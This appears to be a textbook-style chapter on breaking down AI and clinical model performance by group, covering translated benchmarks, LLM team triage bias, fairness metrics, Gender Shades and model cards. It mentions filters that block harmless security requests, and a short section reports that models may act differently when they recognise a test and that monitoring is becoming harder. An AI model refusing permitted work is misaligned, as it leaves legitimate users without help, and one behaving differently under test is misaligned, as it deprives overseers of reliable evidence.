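The simplest way to test a model in many languages is to translate an English benchmark. The questions are then the same in every language, so a lower score in Thai than in English can't be due to harder questions. But a small gap between languages on such a test is weak evidence that speakers of both languages get equally good help.

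One reason is that a translated question keeps its original setting. A question from the US medical licensing exam assumes US drugs, guidelines and emergency services in any language. The same problem occurs within English. In one of the Oxford conversations, a model gave a user in the UK part of a US phone number and then recommended calling "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. In a multiple-choice exam, the model only has to pick a letter, so the exam wouldn't reveal this mistake. It also doesn't test how well the model writes in the language or whether it asks sensible follow-up questions.

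Translators also write standard, correct sentences, whereas many people write in dialect, misspell words or switch between two languages. This is covariate shift, because the illness is the same and only the description differs. The two users who got opposite advice about the same headache had written very similar messages, both in English. Dialect changes the wording far more, so it is worth testing separately, although this example can't show which dialects the model would handle worse.

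Translation errors create the opposite problem, because they lower a language's score for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Scores are also less precise on small benchmarks. With 236 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about five points either way.

Developers can instead write the questions with the people who will use the system, as *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) does for health chatbots. Such questions can cover local medicines, clinics and ways of describing pain. But scores in two languages are then no longer comparable, because the questions differ. A developer needs both kinds of test to find out whether the system does worse in a language and whether speakers of that language get usable advice.

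### Results by kind of request

Because users choose their own tasks, a model that improves on average can get worse for some users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model, gives examples from safety tests. Overall, the model behaved much like its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, but slightly fewer of its responses to single messages were harmless, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance.

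The system a developer tests may also differ from the one the public gets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, and Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted users. The card reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the cybersecurity tests, but Fable 5.1 has extra filters that still block some harmless requests in that field. This would make no difference to someone drafting a letter, but someone doing legitimate security work with Fable 5.1 may get a refusal where the Mythos 5.1 results would suggest a good answer.

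### Five copies of a model and one changed word

Some developers now combine several language models into teams that discuss a case before deciding, hoping the models will correct each other's errors. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tests whether such teams also correct bias.

The researchers wrote short descriptions of 120 real emergency department cases and made several versions of each that differed by a single word, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Each team had five copies of one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The copies first answered independently, then spent two rounds reading some or all of each other's answers and revising their own. A final step combined the results into one decision, including a triage level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The researchers tested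 five models with four patterns of who reads whom, and ran each of the 20 set-ups three times.

In all 20 set-ups, the teams gave the Black version more urgent triage on average, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. One Llama team's difference was 0.039, because it rated the Black version one level more urgent in 14 of 360 paired decisions. The models' ordinary mistakes were much larger, averaging between 0.7 and 1 level. But ordinary mistakes go in both directions, and no Llama team ever gave the White version more urgent triage. Wang and colleagues count this as a harm even though it favors Black patients, because emergency departments have limited staff and urgency should depend on the illness.

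We can't expect discussion to remove a bias that all the copies share. Suppose each copy's error is *b* + *e*, where *b* is the shared bias and *e* is random and different for each copy. Averaging five answers cuts the typical size of the random part by more than half but leaves *b* unchanged.

### Why testing the members separately was not enough

Testing one model at a time can detect an effect of race on triage if the test uses matched pairs of cases that differ only in the race label. Before any discussion, changing the label changed the triage level in 6% to 11% of readings, usually toward more urgent care for the Black version. Such a test can't determine how large the difference will be after the team has decided.

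Suppose a model's answer changes with the race label 10% of the time, and five copies of the model decide by majority vote. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of changing its answer for every patient, the majority changes less than 1% of the time, so the vote removes almost all of the bias. If all five copies change on the same 10% of patients, the vote removes none of it. For a patient on whom each copy has an independent 60% chance of changing, the majority changes 68% of the time, so the vote increases the bias. Because a single copy changes 10% of the time in both of the first two cases, only a test of the whole team can distinguish them.

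In the experiment, most of the copies shared the same bias. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which three of the five copies rated the Black version a full level more urgent. The other two had rated both versions the same but switched to the majority's view after one round.

The paper also argues that every model has a discussion pattern that amplifies its bias, but the evidence for this is much weaker. One team counts as amplifying because its difference rose from 0.044 to 0.047, a change of one decision in 360. The patterns also seem to matter less than chance. Among the Mistral teams, the difference ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 before the copies had read each other's answers, when the pattern could not yet have had any effect. Averaged over all 20 set-ups, the difference was 0.044 both before and after discussion. The teams therefore passed the bias on almost unchanged, which is still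 a problem for anyone relying on discussion to remove it.

The evidence from a separate test by sex is even more tentative, because the test used one model. In ten cases, the scans recommended during the discussion differed by sex, always in favor of men, but the difference had disappeared by the final decision.

Telling the final step to ignore race, or hiding the race word from it, changed the difference by at most about 0.02 of a level, because the copies' triage scores already reflected the word. Warning every copy about stereotypes raised the average difference from 0.044 to 0.071. Removing the word from every copy's input eliminates the difference because the two versions become identical. Removing race from real patient records is harder because other details can reveal it.

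This was a controlled test of research systems that no hospital uses. Only one word differed, so that word must have caused any consistent difference in the decisions. Comparing real Black and white patients would make the cause harder to isolate, because the patients would differ in other ways. But the experiment involved no clinicians who could overrule the team and no patients who waited longer because of its decisions. It also used cases from a single source, so it can't show how often such differences occur in practice or how much harm they do.

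### When the model recognizes a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. If it does, the test results are a poor guide to its behavior in use, even with the same users, languages and requests. Fixing this would require tests that the model could not tell apart from ordinary use; adding more subgroups would not help. Developers can also monitor a model in use, typically by having another model review its actions and written reasoning. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, judging by the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

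## When a breakdown by group misleads

Results by group exposed the unequal errors of the face-search software and the welfare model. But results can differ between groups without the model being at fault, and a model with equal results may still not serve both groups well.

### One test at two prevalences

Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 5% of another. In both groups, a test detects 80% of people with the disease and clears 90% of people without it.

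| Per 1,000 people | 20% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Missed | 40 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 30% |
| Share of cleared people who are ill | 5% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 89.5% |

The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right. It matters most to a patient who has just had a positive result, and it is much lower for the 5% group. However, the test is slightly more accurate for that group, and their negative results are more likely to be right.

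A developer learns more from the sensitivity and specificity, which are the same in both groups. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by 80% / 10% = 8 in either group. So the 30% is not evidence that the test works badly for the 5% group, and balancing the training data between the groups would not be the fix.

A regulator needs to know the counts and what happens after a flag. Ninety-five false alarms per 1,000 people may be acceptable if the next step is a blood test, but not if it is surgery. Requiring the same positive predictive value in both groups would be a mistake. If test scores follow bell curves of equal width among sick and healthy people, raising the threshold in the 5% group until 67% of flags were correct would cut sensitivity there from 80% to about 44%.

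Some measures avoid the problem. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) shows that balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, stays the same at any prevalence if both are fixed. There are many other metrics to choose from. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, counted 62 fairness metrics in 41 studies.

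### An ideal model with unequal results

The example above assumed equal error rates, but even the best possible model will usually not have them, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. By "best possible" they mean a model that gives each person the true risk among people with the same inputs, so more data could not improve it.

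Suppose patients with one kind of record have a 5% risk of a heart attack and patients with another kind have a 40% risk, whichever group they belong to. In group A, 20% of people have the high-risk kind, compared with 60% in group B, perhaps because more people in group B smoke. An ideal model that flags every high-risk record catches 67% of heart attacks in group A and 92% in group B. It also wrongly flags 14% of the people who stay well in group A and 49% in group B.

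The model treats identical records the same way, and 40% of its flags are correct in each group. Sensitivity is lower in group A because a third of that group's heart attacks happen to people whose records look low-risk. But AUC is higher in group A (0.77 against 0.72), so the direction of the gap depends on the measure.

To raise group A's sensitivity to 92%, a developer would have to flag 77% of its low-risk people at random, because their records are indistinguishable. Suppose doctors think that catching one heart attack is worth four false alarms. Per 1,000 people in group A, the original model catches 80 heart attacks and raises 120 false alarms, for a net benefit of 80 − 120/4 = 50. The supposedly fairer version catches 111 and raises about 705 false alarms, for a net benefit of about −65, which is worse for group A than using no model.

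*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, from THIS Institute at the University of Cambridge, proposes judging models by this kind of calculation for each group. The institute warns that fairness corrections often make a model worse for the groups it served well without improving it for the others. It also gives an example of a gap caused by the tool itself. Some genetic tools for dosing blood thinners worked well for people of European ancestry but left out important variants common in African Americans. Better inputs could narrow that gap, whereas changing a threshold would only redistribute the errors.

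### Causal diagrams for differences between groups

Pfohl and colleagues predict which gaps a model should have by drawing diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In some diagrams the inputs cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease, and in others the outcome causes the inputs, as pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. A double-headed arrow represents an unobserved factor that varies between groups, such as exposure to pollution. Group membership itself is not treated as a cause of the inputs or the outcome.

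Four simple diagrams describe the same kinds of shift between groups that can occur between a test and later use.

| Diagram | Differs between groups | Same in both groups | What accounts for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Mix of inputs | Risk for a given record | The inputs |
| Outcome shift | Risk for a given record | Mix of inputs | The risk scores, if the model is ideal for each group |
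| Label shift | Prevalence | How the condition looks | The outcome, if the model does not use group membership |
| Presentation shift | How the condition looks | Prevalence | The risk scores, if the model is ideal for each group |

The heart-attack example shows covariate shift, and the test at two prevalences shows label shift. Real groups often differ in more than one way, and then a difference in inputs or in outcome rates alone doesn't explain the gap.

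In all of these diagrams, an ideal model is calibrated in every group if it can use group membership wherever that adds information, but it may still perform better in some groups than in others. Sensitivity and false positive rates are guaranteed to be equal across groups only under label shift, and only if the model does not use group membership.

This has an awkward consequence. If the developer of the test in the first example let it use group membership, it would require stronger evidence before flagging someone from the 5% group. Its risk estimates would improve, but the equal error rates would disappear. Equal error rates can therefore mean that a developer left out useful information. (The same tension between calibration and equal errors divided people over Amsterdam's welfare model.)

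The argument assumes, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge, that accurate prediction for every group is the right goal and that the recorded outcomes are correct. Amsterdam's labels were staff members' opinions, so the second assumption might well have been false there. Accurately predicting a real disparity also doesn't show that the disparity is acceptable.

### When the data leave people out

Unrepresentative data can create or hide a gap between groups. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have a disease, and the test for it has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both. Half of the sick people in group B never reach a clinic, so they are missing from the data. In the data, 47% of the people flagged in group A are sick, compared with 31% in group B. In the whole population, the figure is 47% for both groups.

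When people are missing from the data, a model can also look better for the group with less access to care. Suppose the model catches 95% of severe cases and 65% of mild ones, and half of the cases in each group are severe. If all of group A's cases reach the clinic but only the severe ones in group B do, the model's sensitivity will appear to be 80% in group A and 95% in group B. The mild cases that the model would miss in group B do not appear in the table.

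Pfohl and colleagues show that the effect of selection on calibration depends on what determines entry to the data. If entry depends only on the inputs or only on group membership, a model that is ideal for each group stays calibrated in the full population. If entry depends only on the outcome, a given score still corresponds to the same risk in every group, but that risk differs from the one the model predicts. If entry depends on the outcome together with the inputs or the group, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups.

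An analyst cannot detect this from the selected data alone, because that would require data on the people who were left out. The analyst has to know or assume how people came to be included. More elaborate statistics do not remove the problem, since the tests described next can be invalid for the same reason.

### Comparing people with similar records

If the data are representative, analysts can check whether a gap comes from a difference in case mix. Pfohl and colleagues choose a control variable, such as the inputs, and weight each person in the test by the probability that someone with the same value of that variable belongs to the group. They then compare the model's performance on the group with its performance on this weighted population.

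In the heart-attack example, with groups of equal size, two thirds of low-risk records and a quarter of high-risk ones belong to group A. Weighting the low-risk and high-risk records in the whole population by these fractions gives it group A's mix, 80% low-risk and 20% high-risk. The weighted population's sensitivity is then 67%, the same as group A's, so the mix of records explains the gap.

The comparison is a conditional independence test. If it controls for the inputs and the model does not use group membership, it tests whether membership helps predict the outcome among people with the same inputs. A difference clearly above or below zero means that it does, and that the model is missing predictive information. If the comparison controls for the risk score instead, it tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group.

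The method requires people from different groups who have similar records. If every young person in the data came from one group and every old person from the other, there would be no similar people to compare.

A more serious weakness is that a bad model can pass. Suppose the model gives the high-risk records a low score because the training data contained few of them. It would make the same error for everyone with such a record, so the weighted difference would still be zero. Yet most of the harm would fall on group B, and more training data could prevent it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that controlling for inputs cannot distinguish this failure from a gap that an ideal model would also have. A developer should therefore check that the model fits those cases well before using a zero difference to dismiss a gap.

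The team tested the theory on simulated data for each diagram, and the results generally matched it. Letting the model use group membership improved its risk estimates except under covariate shift or when the groups' inputs barely overlapped. It did not always improve both sensitivity and specificity, because one often rose while the other fell.

The team also trained models on US census survey data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance, and compared results by race and ethnicity. For income, the inputs explained much of the difference between groups, and adding race and ethnicity to the model helped only a little. For insurance, the inputs generally did not explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. A table of results by group would show unequal performance on both tasks,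 but only the insurance results suggest the model lacks important information about the groups.

Fit also mattered for the income model, whose scores were miscalibrated for people in the category "Other". Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the category's small share of the data may have caused the miscalibration. Because nobody knows the true causal diagram for these data, the experiments show that the method can distinguish the two patterns but do not prove why either arose.

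### Ranking people from different groups

Reporting AUC for each group has a different weakness, because an AUC calculated within a group compares only that group's sick and healthy members. Suppose a model gives healthy people in group A a score of 4 and sick people 5, while healthy people in group B get 8 and sick people 9. The AUC is a perfect 1 in both groups. But if a clinic treats the people with the highest scores first, every healthy person in group B comes before every sick person in group A.

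*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes the overall AUC as a weighted sum of four parts, two for pairs within a group and two for pairs across groups. With equal groups and equal prevalence, each part has a weight of a quarter. In the example, the model ranks every pair correctly except those with a sick person from A and a healthy person from B, so the overall AUC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75.

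Wang, Hong and colleagues measured this for PREVENT in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (August 2026). PREVENT is an equation that predicts a person's ten-year risk of disease from clogged arteries, such as a heart attack. Their test set had 166,088 US patients, of whom 2,934 developed the disease. They proposed a "group-level" AUC, which uses every pair of patients with at least one member from the group. They also calculated concordance, a similar measure that accounts for when people fell ill.

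| Group | AUC within group | Group-level AUC | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

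PREVENT ranked people about equally well within each racial or ethnic group. The group-level figures differ much more, which supports the claim that a table of separate AUCs is incomplete.

They do not establish who is worse off, though. PREVENT does worst for Asian and Hispanic patients by group-level AUC but best for them by group-level concordance, and the results for people with public insurance also reverse. Wang and colleagues describe the two patterns as "related but not identical", which understates the difference. Chance is unlikely to explain it. If events were spread evenly, about 320 Hispanic patients fell ill, which would give an AUC a margin of error of only about 0.025. The two measures count somewhat different pairs of patients, but Wang and colleagues do not explain in their discussion why that would reverse the order.

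A group-level AUC also depends on prevalence. If many people in a group fall ill, most of its cross-group pairs match a sick member with a healthy outsider, and if few do, most match a healthy member with a sick outsider. One kind of pair may be much easier to rank than the other, so even an ideal model can have unequal group-level AUCs. It is useful to check calibration by group as well, because if scores match the true risks in every group, the model cannot be placing a whole group too high or too low. A calibration check would reveal the problem in the example with scores of 4, 5, 8 and 9.

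### Overall figures that group figures cannot rebuild

Accuracy is collapsible, meaning the overall figure is a weighted average of the group figures. Sensitivity is also collapsible, if each group is weighted by its share of the people with the condition. The AUC is not collapsible. Two groups can each have an AUC of 1 while the overall AUC is 0.75, which no weighted average of the group figures could produce. The pneumonia model trained at two hospitals had the opposite pattern, with a higher AUC on the mixed images than within either hospital.

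*Collapsibility of performance metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2026), by Matos, Van Calster, Riley, Dhiman and Collins, is about this property in medical models. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, cite it and examine how the property affects the choice between two models, where one can be better in every group and still be worse overall.

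One of their constructions extends the example above by adding a group C, where healthy people score 12 and sick people 13. The model still has an AUC of 1 in each group, but it gets only half of the cross-group pairs right. With three equal groups and equal prevalence, a third of pairs are within a group, so the overall AUC is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.67. Suppose a second model has an AUC of 0.71 for every kind of pair. The first model is better in each group and in any mixture of two groups, where its AUC is at least 0.75, but it is worse when all three groups are present in equal numbers.

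This can happen with real scores too. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods for estimating how likely a language model's answers are to be wrong, using 11,019 answers on four tasks, which are the groups here. In 239 pairs of methods, one method had the higher AUC on all four tasks. In 66 of those pairs, the other method had the higher AUC on some mixture of the tasks.

The 66 reversals arose partly because the search looked for mixtures that cause them, and they are sensitive to how the answers are marked. The search found 62 reversals in one half of the data, but only 13 persisted in the other half under all three ways of marking the answers. A separate test on images was more reassuring. In 15 comparisons, one method was better for every family of image damage, and no mixture of the families reversed any of those results.

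Adjusting each method's scores to have the same distribution in every task removed all 66 reversals. In medicine, the same adjustment would erase real differences in risk between groups. A hospital that uses one list for all patients is better off testing the models on its own mix of patients and publishing both the overall AUC and the group results.

### Borrowing data for small groups

Breaking results down by sex, age and ethnicity together soon leaves groups with very few people. As *KAISEN* (2026) points out, finding no significant gap between such small groups is only weak evidence that no gap exists.

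*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses data from other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. Its estimate falls between the group's own average, which is unbiased but noisy, and the overall average, which is stable but hides all differences between groups. The larger the group, the more the estimate relies on that group's own data.

Suppose a model is wrong for 30% of the 20 people tested in one group and for 15% of people overall, and that true error rates typically differ between groups by about five percentage points. A simplified version of the calculation gives the group's own figure a weight of about 28% and estimates its error rate at 19%. If the 30% came from 500 people, the weight would be 91% and the estimate 29%.

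The full method has separate terms for each trait and for their combination, so its estimate for older women can use results for other women and for older men. It assumes that these effects follow bell curves and sets the widths of those curves with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that predicts an estimate's squared error without using the true values. A hospital can also use results from other users of the same model, who need to share only group averages, group sizes and an estimate of the variance.

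Using one organization's data, SureMap was always competitive with strong existing methods on speech recognition and tabular data, and clearly more accurate in some settings where groups were defined by a combination of traits. Adding data from other organizations, even just one, significantly improved its accuracy in every setting tested. SureMap was the only method that was consistently more accurate than both the separate group averages and the overall average.

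These results measure how close the estimates are on average across groups, not how well the method finds the worst group. If the true error rate in the example was 30%, SureMap's estimate of 19% would hide much of the problem. The method also assumes that individual results vary equally in every group. Khodak and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it is false for simple error rates, because individual results vary more in a group with a 30% error rate than in one with a 15% error rate. A report that uses SureMap should print the raw counts beside the adjusted figures.

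### Testing who declined after deployment

A breakdown made before release cannot show which group the model will do worse on later. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, describe a hypothetical model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. That small drop could come from a 20-point drop for 10% of the patients and no change for the rest.

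The SHIFT method has two stages. The first tests whether there is any subgroup above a chosen size on which the model's performance fell by more than a chosen amount. It also splits that fall into the part due to covariate shift and the part due to outcome shift.

If the first stage finds a decline, the second tests whether a change in one or a few variables, such as the way a hospital records a diagnosis, could explain it. Methods like AFISP, which found weak groups in patient records, search one dataset for poor performance. SHIFT instead looks for a decline between two datasets and does not need a full causal diagram.

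In simulations, SHIFT identified the relevant shifts. In experiments on real data, it found subgroups that people could describe, and targeted corrections based on its results improved the models' performance. Targeted corrections are promising because retraining on all the new data can change predictions for patients for whom the model already worked well.

With little data, the first stage will often miss a real decline, and the second may keep many wrong explanations because it drops only those the data rule out. Singh and colleagues leave a human expert to decide which explanation is the real cause. SHIFT also needs recorded outcomes from both places and variables that describe the affected group.

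### Why publish an imperfect breakdown?

Pfohl and colleagues recommend using controlled comparisons alongside ordinary breakdowns, which often reveal differences that need explaining. In the police face search, for example, the overall false positive rate did not show how much higher the rate was for Black women.

A gap can also matter to patients when the model is not at fault. In the heart-attack example, with groups of equal size, the ideal model's overall sensitivity is 84%. A clinic that knew only this figure would have no reason to worry about group A, where the model misses a third of heart attacks. With the breakdown by group, the clinic could look for another test to catch heart attacks in patients whose records look safe.

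## Model cards: publishing results by group before release

Researchers have compared the errors of face-recognition systems across groups since the early 2000s, but companies rarely published such results for their own products. An outside audit in 2018 drew wide attention to the problem. Later that year, a team that included one of the auditors proposed the model card as a standard way to publish results by group.

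### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces in photographs as male or female. The researchers first examined two existing benchmarks: IJB-A, a US government set designed to be geographically diverse, and Adience, a set for testing programs that classify faces by sex and age. They sorted the people in both by skin type, counting the three darkest types on dermatologists' six-point Fitzpatrick scale as darker. Both sets contained few darker-skinned women, so the researchers built a third, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

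| Benchmark | People | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

On the new benchmark, the programs got the sex wrong for these shares of each group:

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
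|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The older benchmarks would have hidden much of this. With the same error rates in each group but IJB-A's mix of people, IBM's overall error would have been 5.1% instead of 12.1%. IJB-A also had only 22 darker-skinned women, too few to measure their error rate well. The new set had about 271, so IBM's 34.7% error rate for them has a confidence interval of roughly 29% to 41%.

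The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so image quality could have caused some of the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and poses. Among these, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one in the other groups. The set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the comparison with them is less certain, but it had about 190 darker-skinned men, so the difference between darker-skinned women and men is well supported. Skin color may not be the direct cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender that are more common among darker-skinned people.

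### The retest after publication

The auditors sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, two months later. All three companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the results. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Program | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
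|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Overall error also fell, by 6 to 8 percentage points, so the programs improved for darker-skinned women without becoming less accurate on average. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that it influenced them. The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos are weaker evidence of the audit's influence, because nobody had run this test on their programs in 2017 and those programs may have been improving too.

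The new versions may also have improved more on formal portraits than on ordinary photographs. The auditors had not given the companies the benchmark, but their paper described it in enough detail to rebuild it. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the retest found. However, IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. The retest also left out some cases, though fewer, because it excluded faces that a program failed to detect. A published error rate for a group is therefore hard to interpret without the decision threshold and the number of cases left out.

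### The nine fields of a model card

Gebru and Raji were among the nine researchers who proposed the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, describe a record of one or two pages with these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, license, contact |
| Intended use | Expected uses and users, and uses to avoid |
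| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance, and which of these the developer tested |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, method of estimating uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Test sets, the reasons for choosing them, and any filtering |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least the mix of groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations |
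| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the test, further tests needed |

Developers should choose the groups based on the model's intended use and on who could suffer most from an error. The card should also cover equipment and surroundings, such as the camera and the lighting, which caused many of the photographs in Thailand's eye clinics to be rejected. Developers list the factors they think matter separately from the ones they tested. For example, Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for a program that detects smiles lists skin type, camera and lighting as relevant, but gives results only by age and sex, because the photographs had no labels for the other factors. Readers can therefore see that nobody has checked how well the program works on darker skin.

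Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting several kinds of error, because people affected by a system may care about different ones, as in the police face search. The smile detector shows why one measure isn't enough. It missed more smiles among men in general, but when it reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for any other group. They say a digital card should ideally let readers move the threshold and see how each group's errors change.

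"Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggests using two test sets, one that resembles the expected users and another of harder cases. For instance, a system for a workplace with a fairly uniform staff should also be tested on children, old people and others from outside the workplace. Ideally, the data are public so that other people can repeat the test.

Developers can create artificial test data when real data are scarce or skewed. The second sample card covers Perspective API's program for detecting abusive comments. Real comments that mention gay people are disproportionately abusive, which makes it hard to isolate how the program responds to the identity term itself. The test therefore used the same template sentences with different identity terms inserted. The program's first version did badly on sentences with "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", and the fifth did much better, so a card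 is useful only if it covers the version in use. Template sentences are much simpler than real comments, a limitation listed in the card.

Results for one trait at a time can be misleading about people with a particular combination of traits. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people overall, but 0.7% of darker-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues compare this to a 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The court noted that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, but the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

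### A fictional card entry

The following entry is invented. It describes SpotCheck 2.1, a program that flags photographs of possible skin cancer for a dermatologist to examine.

| Group | Cancers in test | Missed | Share missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin, under 60 | 240 | 19 | 8% | 5–12% |
| Lighter skin, 60 and over | 410 | 37 | 9% | 7–12% |
| Darker skin, under 60 | 22 | 4 | 18% | 7–39% |
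| Darker skin, 60 and over | 38 | 9 | 24% | 13–39% |
| All | 710 | 69 | 10% | 8–12% |

- Test data: one photograph per patient, from four clinics that supplied no training data. Patients reported their own skin type.
- Threshold: 0.30. Photographs that the program rejected count as missed.
- False alarms: in a separate table.
- Not tested: photographs that patients take at home, patients under 18, cancers under the nails.

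The program missed 13 of 60 cancers in darker skin (22%, with an interval of 13% to 34%) and 56 of 650 in lighter skin (9%, 7% to 11%). This is good evidence that it misses a larger share of cancers in darker skin. There is no good evidence that the miss rate depends on age among darker-skinned patients, because the rates in the two age groups, 18% of 22 cancers and 24% of 38, could easily differ by chance. A clinic with many darker-skinned patients would have reason to run its own test before using the program, and a company planning a phone app would learn that the card contains no evidence about home photographs.

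Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's accuracy depends on the honesty and care of the people who write it, and that standardization is unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon. They also recommend outside audits.

### Who tests, when, on whom and why

Barocas, Guo and colleagues go through the decisions behind such a table in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021). The first is the evaluation's purpose, because finding out whether a gap exists is much easier than finding out why. For example, a US government test of face recognition found that systems failed to match Asian people's photographs more often, but the time between each person's two photographs differed between groups, which may have been the real cause. Barocas and colleagues consider most of the famous evaluations exploratory, meaning that they are good for raising suspicions but can't settle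 them.

A test can allow for such differences by keeping conditions constant, but this may hide a gap between groups. Poor lighting makes face detection worse for everyone, and especially for people with darker skin, so a test with only well-lit faces would understate the gap. Testing each group under a range of conditions avoids this but needs far more data.

Developers can test a system before release, examine its parts and fix the problems they find. Outsiders usually see only the outputs, often only once the product is on sale, but people are more likely to believe their findings. Outsiders may also think of groups that the developer overlooked. Giving them access before release combines some of these advantages. Such testing still can't show how staff will respond to the system at work, which is why Barocas and colleagues also discuss small pilots where the system will be used, like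 the one Amsterdam ran.

Evaluators usually choose a few groups that already face discrimination, since a system's errors could add to existing injustice. They must also decide between social categories, such as race, and visible traits, such as skin tone. Skin tone is closer to what a camera records, but results by skin tone aren't enough to tell whether a system treats Black people worse.

### Groups that nobody recorded

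Many datasets do not record people's race, sex or age, and developers often cannot contact the people in them to ask. A developer could pay workers to guess these traits, or use another AI system to do it, but the guesses are sometimes wrong and impose labels that people might reject.

Wrong group labels especially distort the results for small groups. Suppose a model misclassifies 30% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the test set, and 10% of everyone else. If a tenth of the group labels in each group are wrong, half of the people labeled as the minority belong to the majority. The minority's measured error rate falls to 20%, and the measured gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to about 10.

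Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking people to identify themselves, or else stating clearly that the labels record how somebody perceived them. Testers can also use public figures whose identities are known, as Gender Shades did for its portraits, though its auditors still inferred sex from names, titles and appearance. Barocas and colleagues think collecting new data from volunteers gives the most reliable answers, since researchers can ask for consent, pay people and recruit enough of each group. Facebook did this with paid actors who gave their own age and gender. But this method is expensive and puts the greatest burden on groups that may already be at a disadvantage. Some people may not want anyone to hold such data about them, even for a test meant to help them. Their reluctance is understandable, since after Gender Shades IBM built a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs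 without the subjects' consent.

Differential privacy, which Mitchell and colleagues also suggest, protects people by adding random noise to the published results, so that one person's presence in the data barely changes them. The noise again distorts the results most for small groups. If it adds three missed cancers to each group's count in the fictional card, the miss rate rises by less than one point for the 410 cases in older people with lighter skin and by 14 points for the 22 in younger people with darker skin. Artificial test data avoid the privacy problem, but somebody must show that the data resemble real cases.

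### How often developers publish results by group

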